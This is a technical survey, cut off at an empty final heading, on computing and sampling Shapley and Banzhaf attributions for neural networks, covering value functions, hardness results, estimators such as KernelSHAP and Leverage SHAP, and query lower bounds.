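# Sampling-based Shapley and Banzhaf attribution for neural networks: what hardness results imply

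## What do Shapley and Banzhaf values say about a neural network?

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are rules for dividing the result of a joint effort among its participants. Lloyd Shapley published his in 1953 as part of the theory of cooperative games, and John Banzhaf proposed his in 1965 to measure each voter's power when votes carry different weights. Researchers now use both to explain machine-learning models. A neural network turns many inputs into a number, such as the probability that a loan applicant will default, and each rule splits that number into one share per input. Such a split is usually called an attribution.

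Shapley and Banzhaf values are both averages over every subset of the inputs, and n inputs have 2^n subsets. For 30 inputs, that means about a billion runs of the network, so practitioners estimate the average by running the network on a random sample of subsets. Theorists have shown that, for cooperative games in general, exact values are hard to compute and any estimator needs a certain number of evaluations to be reliable. How much these results matter for attributing a network's output depends on which game the network defines, what kind of error is acceptable, and whether the algorithm has access to the network's internals.

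### Turning a network into a game

A coalitional game consists of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, meaning every subset of the players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) stress in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that a network is not yet such a game. It requires a complete vector of inputs, and its definition doesn't cover missing inputs. Someone has to decide who the players are and what replaces a player who is absent from a coalition.

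The players are usually the features of one particular case, such as an applicant's income or a patient's blood pressure. For text they can be tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model takes as input, and for images they can be patches of neighbouring pixels, which keeps n manageable. Parts of the network can also be players. In *Analysing Neural Network Topologies*, Stier, Gianini and colleagues (2018) made each neuron of a hidden layer a player and defined v(S) as the network's classification accuracy with only the neurons in S left in place, minus its accuracy with none of them. They also describe a game whose players are whole layers, in which extra connections carry the signal past any absent layer. They note that accuracy is an awkward payoff because a network can classify better after losing a neuron. Accuracy also takes more computation, since each v(S) requires a pass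 over a whole test set, perhaps 10,000 examples, while attributing one prediction can require only one run per coalition.

Feature attribution explains the output of a network f on an input x. Features in a set S keep their values from x, and the value function is the rule for handling the remaining features. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the value functions in common use.

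The baseline value function replaces the features outside S with values from a fixed reference vector z, so v(S) = f(x_S; z_rest), which takes one run of the network to compute. Okhrati and Lipani (2020), in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, used an all-zeros reference when they attributed the outputs of small fully connected networks. The choice of reference can change the attributions substantially. In a linear model that Chen and colleagues use as an example, an all-zeros baseline gives a man's gender an attribution of 0 if the data code male as 0 and −10 if they code male as 1, although the two versions of the model make the same predictions.

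The interventional value function replaces the single reference with random draws z from the data, made without regard to the features that are present, so v(S) is the average of f(x_S; z_rest) over z. Chen and colleagues prefer to call it "marginal". With a finite background dataset, this is the average of baseline games, one per row. Shapley and Banzhaf values are linear in v, so the interventional attributions are the average of the baseline attributions, as *QuadraSHAP* (2026) explains. A background dataset may consist of a single row, so anything that is hard for baseline games is also hard for interventional games with arbitrary background data.

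The conditional value function draws the absent features from their distribution given the present ones: v(S) = E[f(z) | z_S = x_S]. If a patient's weight is present and body mass index is absent, it draws only body mass indices that fit the weight. This gives the same game as the interventional rule when the features are statistically independent, but the results can differ greatly when they are not. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) consider two features, x and y, and the model f = y², which ignores x. Nearly all the data have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, equally often. The row to explain is a very rare one with x = y = 5, where the prediction is 25, against an average close to 2.5. Conditioning on either x = 5 or y = 5 singles out this row, so x and y each get 11.25. Under the interventional rule, y gets the whole 22.5 and x gets nothing.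 Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, where the conditional game gave nonzero attributions to all seven of the ten features that the model did not use.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes the dispute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional game confuses association with causation, and they recommend the interventional game for nearly everything. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional game runs the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data, which can inflate the attributions of strongly correlated features. Chen and colleagues keep both, using the interventional game to find which features the model's formula uses and the conditional game to find which features carry information about its output.

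That division of labour seems sensible, but computing the conditional game also requires the distribution of the data, even when every weight of the network is known. This distribution usually has to be estimated, which is hard. In an example from Chen and colleagues, few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, so there is almost no data to average over. Any difficulty may therefore come from the data and have little to do with the network. The baseline game involves only the network and two input vectors, which makes it the clearest setting for asking what hardness results imply.

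### The two averages

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in v when i joins. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both average this change over the coalitions that i can join, but with different weights.

For the Shapley value, let the players join one at a time in a random order and record what i adds on arrival. A given set S comes before i, and everyone else after, in |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orders, so the average is

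φ_i = Σ_S ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where S runs over all coalitions without i. The Banzhaf value gives all 2^(n−1) of these coalitions the same weight:

β_i = ( 1 / 2^(n−1) ) · Σ_S ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The Shapley weights give every coalition size the same total, 1/n, where n is the number of players. The Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally, and since most subsets contain about half of the players, most of its weight falls on mid-sized coalitions. With 101 players, coalitions of 40 to 60 other players carry about 96% of the weight in the Banzhaf value and about 21% in the Shapley value.

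*Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) lists the formal properties of the two values side by side. Under either value, a dummy player, whose marginal contribution is zero in every coalition, gets zero; interchangeable players get equal shares; and the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game. The Shapley value is also efficient: the shares add up to v(all) − v(none). In any single order of joining, the marginal contributions telescope to that difference, so their average over all orders does too. This argument assumes nothing about v, so the shares still add up to the difference when v is a network's accuracy. Stier and colleagues doubted that efficiency survives in this case because Shapley proved his theorem for games in which joining forces never loses value.

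For a network with independent features, the Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. This identity fails for Banzhaf values, as Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025) note in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* The Shapley value is the only one of the "probabilistic values", a family of weighted averages of marginal contributions, that has efficiency, according to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025). The Banzhaf value instead has 2-efficiency, which means that if two players merge into one, the merged player's value is the sum of their two values.

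### A neuron with weights 4, 2, 1, 1

A single threshold neuron can illustrate all of this. Suppose it has four inputs with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum is at least 5 and 0 otherwise. The input to explain is all ones and the baseline is all zeros, so a coalition has value 1 exactly when its weights add up to at least 5. Game theorists call this a weighted voting game, with the weights as votes and the threshold as the quota.

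The sum reaches 5 exactly when the first input and at least one other are on. The first input therefore changes the output in 7 of the 8 coalitions of the other three, all except the empty one. Each of the other inputs changes the output in only 1 of 8 coalitions, the one containing just the first input. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the inputs can join. The first input changes the output unless it joins before all the others, so its value is 3/4. Each of the other inputs changes the output only if it joins second, directly after the first input, which has probability 1/4 · 1/3 = 1/12.

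| Input | Weight | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7/8 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Sum | | 5/4 | 1 |

The second input has twice the weight of the third but the same attribution. This is correct, because both values depend only on the function the neuron computes, and many sets of weights give the same function. For example, a neuron with weights 3, 1, 1, 1 and threshold 4 computes the same function on these inputs, and its second and third weights are equal.

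The choice of players also affects the two values differently. If the neuron's first two inputs are merged into one player of weight 6, that player reaches the threshold alone, the other two inputs become dummies, and the merged player's value is 1 under both rules. Before the merge, the two inputs' Banzhaf values also summed to 1 (7/8 + 1/8), but their Shapley values summed to 5/6. Shapley values should shift in the same way when pixels are grouped into patches.

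Banzhaf values from different papers may not be directly comparable because papers normalize them differently. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) divides by 2^n instead of 2^(n−1), which would give the first input a value of 7/16. Dividing by 2^n halves any additive error but doesn't affect computational difficulty or relative error.

### One formula for both values

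Fix a probability p, let each player other than i join independently with probability p, and ask what i adds on average:

e_i(p) = Σ_S p^|S| · (1 − p)^(n−1−|S|) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

At p = 1/2 every coalition has the same probability, so e_i(1/2) is the Banzhaf value. The average of e_i(p) over all p from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value. If each player arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, the players arrive in a random order, and when i arrives at time p, each of the others has arrived earlier with probability p, independently. Direct integration gives the same result, since the integral of p^s (1 − p)^(n−1−s) from 0 to 1 is s! (n−1−s)!/n!, which is the Shapley weight of a coalition of size s.

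For the neuron, the first input has e(p) = 1 − (1 − p)³, which is 7/8 at p = 1/2 and averages to 3/4. The other inputs have e(p) = p(1 − p)², which is 1/8 at p = 1/2 and averages to 1/12.

The formula goes back to the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who extended v from coalitions to the whole cube of participation probabilities. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) follows him in writing the Shapley value as the integral of a slope along the cube's main diagonal. The Banzhaf value is the slope at the centre of the cube (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012, *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*). *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) interprets both values as averages over unknown participation probabilities. Averaging over a single probability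 shared by all players gives the Shapley value, while averaging separately over a different probability for each player gives the Banzhaf value.

In a baseline game, p is the share of features that come from the real input x. With many features, the Banzhaf value describes how the network behaves on inputs that take about half their features from x and half from the baseline. The Shapley value describes the network's behavior across the whole range, from inputs close to the baseline to inputs close to x. Several sampling estimators use this formula directly to draw their coalitions.

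### Five things one might want to compute

"Computing an attribution" can mean any of five tasks, and they differ greatly in difficulty. Written for the Shapley value (the Banzhaf versions just replace φ by β), they are:

- exact value: output φ_i itself, as a fraction;
- additive approximation: output a number within ε of φ_i, on the scale of the network's output;
- relative approximation: output a number within ε · |φ_i| of φ_i;
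- zero test: decide whether φ_i = 0;
- comparison: decide whether φ_i is larger than φ_j.

A randomised algorithm may also fail with some small probability.

With ε = 0.1, an additive approximation of the Shapley value of the neuron's second input, which is 1/12 or about 0.083, may return 0, while a relative approximation must return a number between 0.075 and 0.092. The difference between the two guarantees can become much larger as n grows. If a neuron has 50 inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 50, it outputs 1 only when all inputs are on, and each input has a Banzhaf value of 1/2^49, or about 2 · 10^−15. Returning 0 then satisfies any additive tolerance a user is likely to set, but violates every relative tolerance below 100%. Each input's Shapley value is 1/50, so the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf values matters here as well as the choice of error.

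Experiments often report neither kind of error. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024), whose tests include neural networks small enough to compute exact values for, divides the squared error of the whole vector of estimates by the squared length of the true vector. An estimator can have a low error by this measure even if its relative error on the small entries is very large.

A relative approximation with ε below 1 also performs the zero test, because it must return exactly 0 if the value is 0 and a nonzero number otherwise. An additive approximation can do this only if ε is smaller than half the smallest nonzero value the game allows. An input can have a value of zero because it never changes the output, which makes it a dummy, or because its contributions cancel. In a neuron with weights 4, 2, 2, 1 and threshold 6, the last input is a dummy despite its positive weight, because the other weights are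 all even and cannot add up to 5. In a single neuron, only dummies have a value of zero, since an input pushes the sum in the same direction in every coalition. With a second layer, contributions can cancel. For example, if a small network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, each input has a marginal contribution of +1 when the other is off and −1 when the other is on. Each input's Shapley and Banzhaf values are therefore zero, even though switching it on or off always changes the output.

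Deciding which of two inputs has the larger value is at least as hard as deciding whether an input's value is zero. Adding an input with weight zero to the network leaves the other values unchanged, and the new input's own value is zero. If comparing φ_i with that value in both directions shows that neither is larger, φ_i is zero. Approximations of either kind can show which of two values is larger only when they are far enough apart. The last three inputs of the neuron are tied, so any ranking of them by noisy estimates is due to chance in the sampling.

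### Queries, weights and complexity classes

An algorithm that only queries the network submits coalitions S and gets back v(S) for each, with no other information about the game. A customer who can run a model over the internet but cannot download it is limited to such queries. The methods that Chen and colleagues class as model-agnostic, which work on a neural network or a decision tree without modification, also rely only on queries. An algorithm that reads the weights can exploit any structure it finds there. Chen and colleagues call such methods model-specific and report that they are much faster but require assumptions about the model.

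An algorithm that can only query the game may lack the information it needs. After any number of queries short of 2^n, there may be two games that fit all the answers but have different values, and no further calculation can tell them apart. Lower bounds on queries rest on this and need no unproved assumptions. An algorithm that reads the weights has all the information, since the numbers 4, 2, 1, 1 and 5 determine every v(S), and with unlimited time it could go through all the coalitions. Its only limit is running time, and proofs that the running time must be long depend on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. A query lower bound therefore doesn't by itself limit an algorithm that reads the weights. But if a network is quick to run, a task that is hard given the weights is also hard for fast sampling methods, because anyone who has the weights can answer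 a sampling method's queries.

Those conjectures concern classes of problems. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. Here the input is the description of the network.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. One such question is whether there is a coalition in which input i changes the output. The coalition is the certificate, and we can check it by running the network twice, with and without input i. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

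coNP is the mirror image, with certificates for "no". "Is input i a dummy?" belongs there, because a single coalition in which i changes the output refutes it.

#P (read "sharp P") contains the problems of counting certificates, such as "In how many coalitions does input i change the output?" For a threshold neuron with positive weights, that count divided by 2^(n−1) is the Banzhaf value in the all-ones example. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every counting problem of this kind, and researchers believe #P-hardness to be the stronger obstacle, since whoever knows the count also knows whether it is zero. Marzouk and colleagues prove hardness results of these types for the exact Shapley values of various neural networks.

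A fully polynomial-time randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS) is an algorithm that achieves any chosen relative error ε with high probability, in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. Some #P-hard counting problems have an FPRAS; a standard example is counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula that is an OR of ANDs. A proof that computing exact values is #P-hard therefore does not rule out good relative approximations.

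## How do sampling estimators work, and how many evaluations do they need?

The number of samples needed to estimate a Shapley or Banzhaf value depends on how much the marginal contributions vary and how precise the estimate has to be. It does not depend on the number of coalitions, so sampling remains feasible even when there are too many coalitions (2^n) to enumerate.

### Permutation sampling

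Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada published the standard estimator for Shapley values in 2009. It draws a random order of the players, adds them to the coalition one by one in that order, and evaluates v after each addition. The change in v when player i is added is one sample of i's marginal contribution, and the estimate of φ_i is the mean of these changes over many orders. In a baseline game, the estimator starts from the reference input, switches the features one by one to their values in x, and runs the network after each switch.

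For the neuron with weights 4, 2, 1, 1 and threshold 5, the order 3, 1, 2, 4 raises the weighted sum from 0 to 1, 5, 7 and then 8. The output changes when input 1 joins, so this order adds a 1 to the average for input 1 and a 0 to the averages for the other three inputs.

One order gives a sample for every player and requires n − 1 new evaluations, since v(none) and v(all) are the same for every order. The changes in v within an order add up to v(all) − v(none), so the estimates also have this sum for any number of sampled orders.

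Castro, Gómez and Tejada derived their error bound from the central limit theorem, which describes the limit as the number of samples goes to infinity. In *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013) objected that the theorem leaves an error of unknown size when the sample is finite and its distribution is unknown. They instead derived bounds that hold for any number of samples.

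Their main tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If m independent samples all lie in an interval of length r, their mean misses the true average by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2mε²/r²). Suppose that v lies between 0 and 1, as a predicted probability does. Marginal contributions then lie in [−1, 1], so r = 2 and the failure probability is at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). This is no larger than δ if

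m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

To get all n players right at once, allow each a failure probability of δ/n. The chance that any of them fails is at most the sum, δ, and the requirement becomes

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

Adding up failure probabilities in this way is valid even when the players' estimates depend on each other, so all players can share the same orders.

With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,950 samples for one player and about 6,640 for 100 players. The number of samples grows only logarithmically with the number of players and does not depend on the network's width, depth or weights. Each sample for one player takes two network runs, or about 5,900 runs in total, while 6,640 orders of 100 players take about 660,000 runs.

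Knowing more about the game reduces the number of samples needed. If adding a player never lowers v, marginal contributions lie in [0, 1] and a quarter as many samples suffice. If the variance σ² of the marginal contributions is known, Maleki and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to get m ≥ σ²/(δε²). The neuron's second input has a marginal contribution of 1 with probability 1/12 and 0 otherwise, so σ² is about 0.076 and 612 samples suffice, compared with 738 from Hoeffding's inequality with r = 1. But the variance is rarely known in advance, and Chebyshev's bound grows much faster as δ shrinks. At δ = 0.001, it requires about 30,600 samples, while Hoeffding's requires about 1,520.

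With 100 players, an error of 0.05 is large compared with the average Shapley value. The values add up to v(all) − v(none), which is at most 1 in size, so they average at most 0.01 in size. An estimate within 0.05 can identify a few dominant features but gives little information about the rest. Reducing ε to 0.001 multiplies the number of network runs by 2,500, to about 1.6 billion. That is still polynomial, but few people would do that many runs to explain one prediction, and much of the later work on estimators tries to get more information from each run.

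### Reusing each evaluation for every player

The same approach works for Banzhaf values, except that one draws coalitions of the other players uniformly and evaluates each with and without player i. Each pair of evaluations is used for only one player's estimate, so estimating values for 100 players takes about 1.3 million evaluations at ε = δ = 0.05.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, avoid this cost. They wanted to value the examples in a training set, where evaluating v means training a model, but their estimator works for any game. It draws m coalitions uniformly from all 2^n and computes, for each player i,

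β̂_i = (mean of v(S) over the sampled S that contain i) − (mean of v(S) over the sampled S that don't)

When each coalition S is sampled uniformly from all subsets of players, the other members of S have the same distribution whether or not S contains player i. The mean value of the sampled coalitions with i minus the mean value of those without i therefore estimates i's average marginal contribution. Every evaluation is used in the estimate for every player.

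Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly, because the number of sampled coalitions that contain i is random. Wang and Jia first show that this number is close to m/2 with high probability and then apply the inequality. They prove that O((1/ε²)·log(n/δ)) evaluations bring all n estimates within ε, a factor of n fewer than with separate samples for each player.

*Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) analyses a version that divides by the expected count m/2 instead of the actual count, which makes the constant explicit. If we also subtract 1/2 from v, which leaves all marginal contributions unchanged, each sampled coalition adds a number between −1 and 1 to each player's average. The calculation for permutation sampling then applies directly, and about 6,640 network runs suffice to estimate all 100 Banzhaf values.

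Reusing evaluations across inputs can make the estimates noisier. Suppose four draws for the neuron give the coalitions {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {1} and {1, 2, 3}, with values 1, 0, 0 and 1. The estimate for input 4 is 0 − 2/3 = −2/3, although switching input 4 on never lowers the output. An average of marginal contributions could not be negative here. As *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* explains, the variance of a reuse estimator depends on the size of v(S), while that of an average of marginal contributions depends on the differences between neighbouring coalitions, which are usually much smaller.

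This can outweigh the savings. *Kernel Banzhaf* compares both estimators on a decision-tree model with 101 features, using 20 evaluations per feature. The median squared error, divided by the squared length of the true vector, was 0.055 with reuse and 0.012 with separate samples. Wang and Jia had found the opposite in a game with ten players. The worst-case figures of 6,640 and 1.3 million runs allow for marginal contributions as large as v. In a game where adding one player changes little, separate sampling can do far better than its bound.

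For Shapley values, Wang and Jia prove that no single sampling distribution makes this simple difference of means correct. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, instead alternate between two distributions. Each coalition drawn from the first updates the "with i" average of every member i, and each coalition drawn from the second updates the "without i" average of every non-member i. After T evaluations, each estimate has variance O(log n/(T − n)), compared with O(n/T) for permutation sampling. An estimator can also use a single distribution if it multiplies each v(S) by a weight that depends on the size of S and whether S contains i.

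### Estimating by regression

KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known estimator in the widely used SHAP software library. It treats the Shapley values as the coefficients of a linear model of the game. Consider all coalitions S other than the empty and the full one, and choose numbers x_1, …, x_n that minimise

Σ_S w(|S|) · ( v(S) − v(none) − Σ_{i∈S} x_i )², with w(s) = 1 / ( C(n, s) · s · (n − s) )

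where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of size s, and the x_i must add up to v(all) − v(none). The solution is exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP solves the same problem using only a random sample of coalitions, which it draws with probabilities proportional to w.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) calls this choice of probabilities heuristic. A more principled choice from statistics is to sample in proportion to leverage scores, which measure how much each data point can influence a least-squares fit. Computing these scores for 2^n coalitions would normally be infeasible, but Musco and Witter show that here a coalition of size s has a score of 1/C(n, s). Their estimator, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size between 1 and n − 1 uniformly and then a random coalition of that size. With 100 players, coalitions of size 1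 or 99 make up about 2% of its draws, compared with about 20% of KernelSHAP's.

Musco and Witter prove that O(n·log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)) evaluations give a fit whose squared error is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, with probability 1 − δ. Write ‖φ‖ for the length of the vector of Shapley values, the square root of the sum of their squares. The error in the values themselves then satisfies

‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ ε · γ · ‖φ‖²

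Here γ is the part of the game that the best linear model does not explain, divided by the part it does. For an additive game, γ is 0 and the estimate is exact.

Kernel Banzhaf does the same for Banzhaf values. Its linear model codes each player as +1/2 when present and −1/2 when absent. With all coalitions weighted equally, the least-squares coefficients are the Banzhaf values. The leverage scores are also all equal, so uniform sampling is the right choice. Kernel Banzhaf needs the same number of evaluations as Leverage SHAP and has the same form of guarantee.

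The inequality applies to the vector as a whole, and γ can be enormous, so it only resembles a guarantee of relative error. In the Banzhaf version, γ is 15/13 for the neuron with weights 4, 2, 1, 1. For the neuron that outputs 1 only when all of its 50 inputs are on, γ is about 2 · 10^13, because a linear model explains almost nothing of such a game. A relative error of 10% for that neuron would require an ε so small that n/(εδ) exceeds the number of coalitions.

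In experiments, the regression estimators do much better than their bounds. *Kernel Banzhaf* reports a median γ of around 100 on data sets small enough to compute it. With γ = 100, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, a relative squared error of 1% requires ε = 0.0001, which makes n/(εδ) 20 million. On the model with 101 features, about 2,000 evaluations gave a median error of 0.0008. This may be partly because γ includes the average level of v, which has no effect on Banzhaf values. Kernel Banzhaf evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, which cancels the average level, but the theorem is the same with or without this pairing.

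Leverage SHAP also uses pairs, and Musco and Witter found that using them cut its error by a factor of about four or more. On eight data sets with decision-tree models, Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of the SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP, which also uses pairs.

### Adalina and the choice of sampling distribution

Li and colleagues prove that, for any game with bounded v, O((n/ε²)·log(1/δ)) evaluations are enough for the error vector to have length at most ε with probability 1 − δ. Their algorithm, Adalina, stores only a few running averages per player, so its memory grows linearly with n. An earlier method by two of the same researchers has nearly the same bound but needs memory proportional to n².

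Adalina draws a size s with probability q_s and then a random coalition S of that size. For Shapley values, it adds v(S)/(q_s·s) to the total of every member of S and subtracts v(S)/(q_s·(n − s)) from the total of every other player. Each player's estimate is their total divided by the number of samples, plus an equal share of v(all) − v(none). Adalina also subtracts the running mean of v from each v(S), which reduces the variance without changing the target, since adding a constant to v doesn't affect the values. Li and colleagues prove that, after T evaluations, the expected squared error is then within a term of order 1/T² of the error from subtracting the best possible constant.

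Earlier analyses bounded the probability that each of the n estimates is off by more than ε/√n, then added up these probabilities, which puts a factor of log n into the bound. Li and colleagues instead apply a concentration inequality to the whole error vector, so the logarithm in their bound does not depend on the number of players.

Their bound also shows which sizes to sample. For Shapley values, the unique distribution that minimises it is q_s ∝ 1/√(s(n − s)), the geometric mean of KernelSHAP's distribution, 1/(s(n − s)), and Leverage SHAP's uniform one. Unbiased estimators that use either of those distributions have an extra factor of log n in their bounds. The result concerns an upper bound, and covers only one family of estimators on bounded games. For games whose values grow with n, Tyler Chen and colleagues constructed an example in 2025 where the uniform distribution does better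 by a factor of √n. Query lower bounds limit how far any method could improve on these bounds.

A bound on the length of the error vector is stricter than the same bound on each value. With 100 players, errors of 0.05 in every value make a vector of length 0.5. If v lies between 0 and 1 and we subtract 1/2 from all its values, the theorem of Li and colleagues for non-adaptive sampling guarantees a length of at most 0.5 with about 12,000 evaluations at δ = 0.05. This is far fewer than the 660,000 for permutation sampling, but the guarantee covers only the typical error, and a single value could still be off by more than 0.05. The constant they prove for the adaptive algorithm is nine times larger.

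Li and colleagues also show that pairing a coalition with its complement always reduces the error if v never changes sign, as with predicted probabilities, but can increase it if v(S) and v(complement of S) tend to have opposite signs.

In the paper's experiments, again with decision trees, Adalina did consistently well for Banzhaf values and most related values. For Shapley values, an unbiased variant of KernelSHAP was sometimes significantly better.

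### Which estimators have guarantees?

Most of these estimators have proven error bounds for finite samples, although papers on computational complexity often describe sampling as a heuristic. The following bounds hold with probability 1 − δ when v lies between 0 and 1.

| Estimator | Value | Evaluations of v | What the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Shapley | about (2n/ε²)·ln(2n/δ) | every value within ε |
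| Sample reuse | Banzhaf | O((1/ε²)·log(n/δ)) | every value within ε |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | Shapley | O((n·log n/ε²)·log(1/δ)) | error vector of length at most ε |
| Adalina | both | O((n/ε²)·log(1/δ)) | error vector of length at most ε |
| Leverage SHAP | Shapley | O(n·log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)) | squared error at most εγ‖φ‖² |
| Kernel Banzhaf | Banzhaf | O(n·log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)) | squared error at most εγ‖β‖² |

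KernelSHAP in its usual form was fairly called a heuristic for years. Musco and Witter write that when they first submitted their paper, nobody had proved a bound for it at any finite sample size, and they credit Tyler Chen and colleagues with the first such proof. Released code can also differ from the algorithm that a proof analyzes. For example, the Leverage SHAP code fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance. Musco and Witter say their proof does not strictly cover this, though they expect the guarantee to hold.

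The regression estimators are biased, meaning that their expected value differs somewhat from the true one. Li and colleagues note that biased estimators mostly have weaker proven bounds than unbiased ones but can be much more accurate in experiments. Some newer methods that first fit a simpler model to the game have no such guarantee. Proxy SPEX, for example, keeps only the most influential terms of a fitted tree model and can miss the exact values even after evaluating all 2^n coalitions.

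### Sampling the background together with the coalitions

Under the interventional value function, computing a single v(S) exactly with 1,000 background rows takes 1,000 runs of the network. Permutation sampling can skip this inner average by drawing one background row z for each random order and switching the features from z to x in that order. The estimate is still unbiased because interventional Shapley values are the averages of baseline Shapley values over z.

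Each change still lies in [−1, 1], so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same number of samples as before. For 100 features and ε = δ = 0.05, about 660,000 runs are enough, whether the background is one row, a million rows, or a distribution that one can only sample from. Similarly, the Banzhaf reuse estimator replaces v(S) with one run on a random coalition S and a random z.

It is better to use the same z before and after a feature joins, because a feature that the network ignores then gets a contribution of exactly zero in every sample. With a fresh z for each run, its expected contribution would still be zero, but the change of background would add noise to every sample. The theorems for Leverage SHAP and Kernel Banzhaf assume exact values of v(S), and both papers report experiments with noisy values.

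Additive estimation of Shapley and Banzhaf values therefore takes polynomial time for every network that runs in polynomial time, under both the baseline and the interventional value function. The only other requirements are a known range for the output and a way to draw background inputs. If the output range has length R instead of 1, the number of samples grows by a factor of R². Depth, width and neuron type matter only because they affect how long each run takes.

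This does not conflict with the hardness of exact computation, because the running time is polynomial in 1/ε, not in the number of digits of ε. Distinguishing the 50-input neuron's Banzhaf values of 2^−49 from zero requires an ε of about 2^−50. For that ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of more than 2^100, far more than the 2^50 coalitions.

### What the conditional value function needs

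Under the conditional value function, the absent features have a different distribution for every coalition. An algorithm that could draw from all of these distributions would need no more samples than before. It would draw one input that agrees with x on S and another that agrees with x on S and i, then take the difference between the network's outputs. These differences also lie in [−1, 1], and their expected value is the attribution of i.

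A data set rarely has enough matching rows to provide such draws. One alternative is to fit a model of the data and draw from that. If the model makes each v(S) wrong by up to η, the attributions can be wrong by up to 2η, and more samples won't reduce this error.

Even with complete knowledge of the distribution, conditional sampling may not be efficient. Suppose that all features but the last are independent coin flips, and that the last is 1 if the others satisfy some logical formula and 0 otherwise. Drawing an input from this distribution is easy, but drawing one whose last feature is 1 requires finding a solution to the formula, which is NP-hard in general. The polynomial-time result therefore extends to the conditional value function only for distributions that allow efficient conditional sampling, such as those with independent features.

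## How many queries does any sampler need, and does a neural network need fewer?

Permutation sampling, sample reuse and Adalina all need a number of evaluations proportional to 1/ε². A query lower bound gives the minimum number of evaluations that any estimator needs, even with unlimited computation between queries.

In *Approximating power indices* (2009), Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for Banzhaf values and knew of no earlier ones. They considered games in which every coalition either wins (v = 1) or loses (v = 0). A player is critical in a coalition if the coalition wins with that player and loses without them.

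### Algorithms without randomness

Bachrach and colleagues first show that a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 2^n/√n queries to find a Banzhaf value with an error below c/√n, where c is a constant. Their proof concerns player n + 1 in a game with n other players, n even. Suppose that any coalition with fewer than n/2 of the others loses and any coalition with more than n/2 of them wins, whether or not player n + 1 belongs to it. A coalition of exactly n/2 of the others loses on its own. There are now two possibilities:

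- these middle coalitions also lose when player n + 1 joins, so player n + 1 is a dummy;
- exactly half of them win when player n + 1 joins, which gives player n + 1 a Banzhaf value of C(n, n/2)/2^(n+1), or about 0.4/√n.

If every query about a middle coalition with player n + 1 returns 0, both possibilities fit the answers until the algorithm has asked about more than half of these coalitions. An algorithm that stops before then must give the same estimate in both cases, so in one of them it is off by at least half the difference between the two values. With 100 other players, the value in the second case is about 0.04, so a deterministic algorithm needs about 5 · 10^28 queries to guarantee an error of at most 0.019. Random sampling achieves the same error with 95% confidence from about 5,100 coalitions, each evaluated with and without the player.

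In the published proof, the larger coalitions instead win only if they contain a smaller winning coalition. Player n + 1 would then be critical in many more coalitions than are counted in the proof. Letting all the larger coalitions win, as above, corrects the count, and the theorem still holds.

In these games, adding a player never turns a win into a loss. Neural networks often lack this property, and without it deterministic algorithms do even worse. Suppose a deterministic algorithm stops after fewer than 2^(n−2) queries on a game with n players, and every answer is 0. The game may be 0 everywhere, or it may be 1 on every unqueried coalition that contains player n and 0 elsewhere. Player n's Banzhaf value is 0 in the first game and more than 1/2 in the second, but the algorithm returns the same estimate for both, so its error can exceed 1/4.

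This argument does not apply to random sampling, because it depends on choosing the game after seeing which coalitions the algorithm picks. If the game is fixed first, the proportion of randomly sampled coalitions in which the player is critical will very probably be close to the proportion among all coalitions.

### Algorithms with randomness

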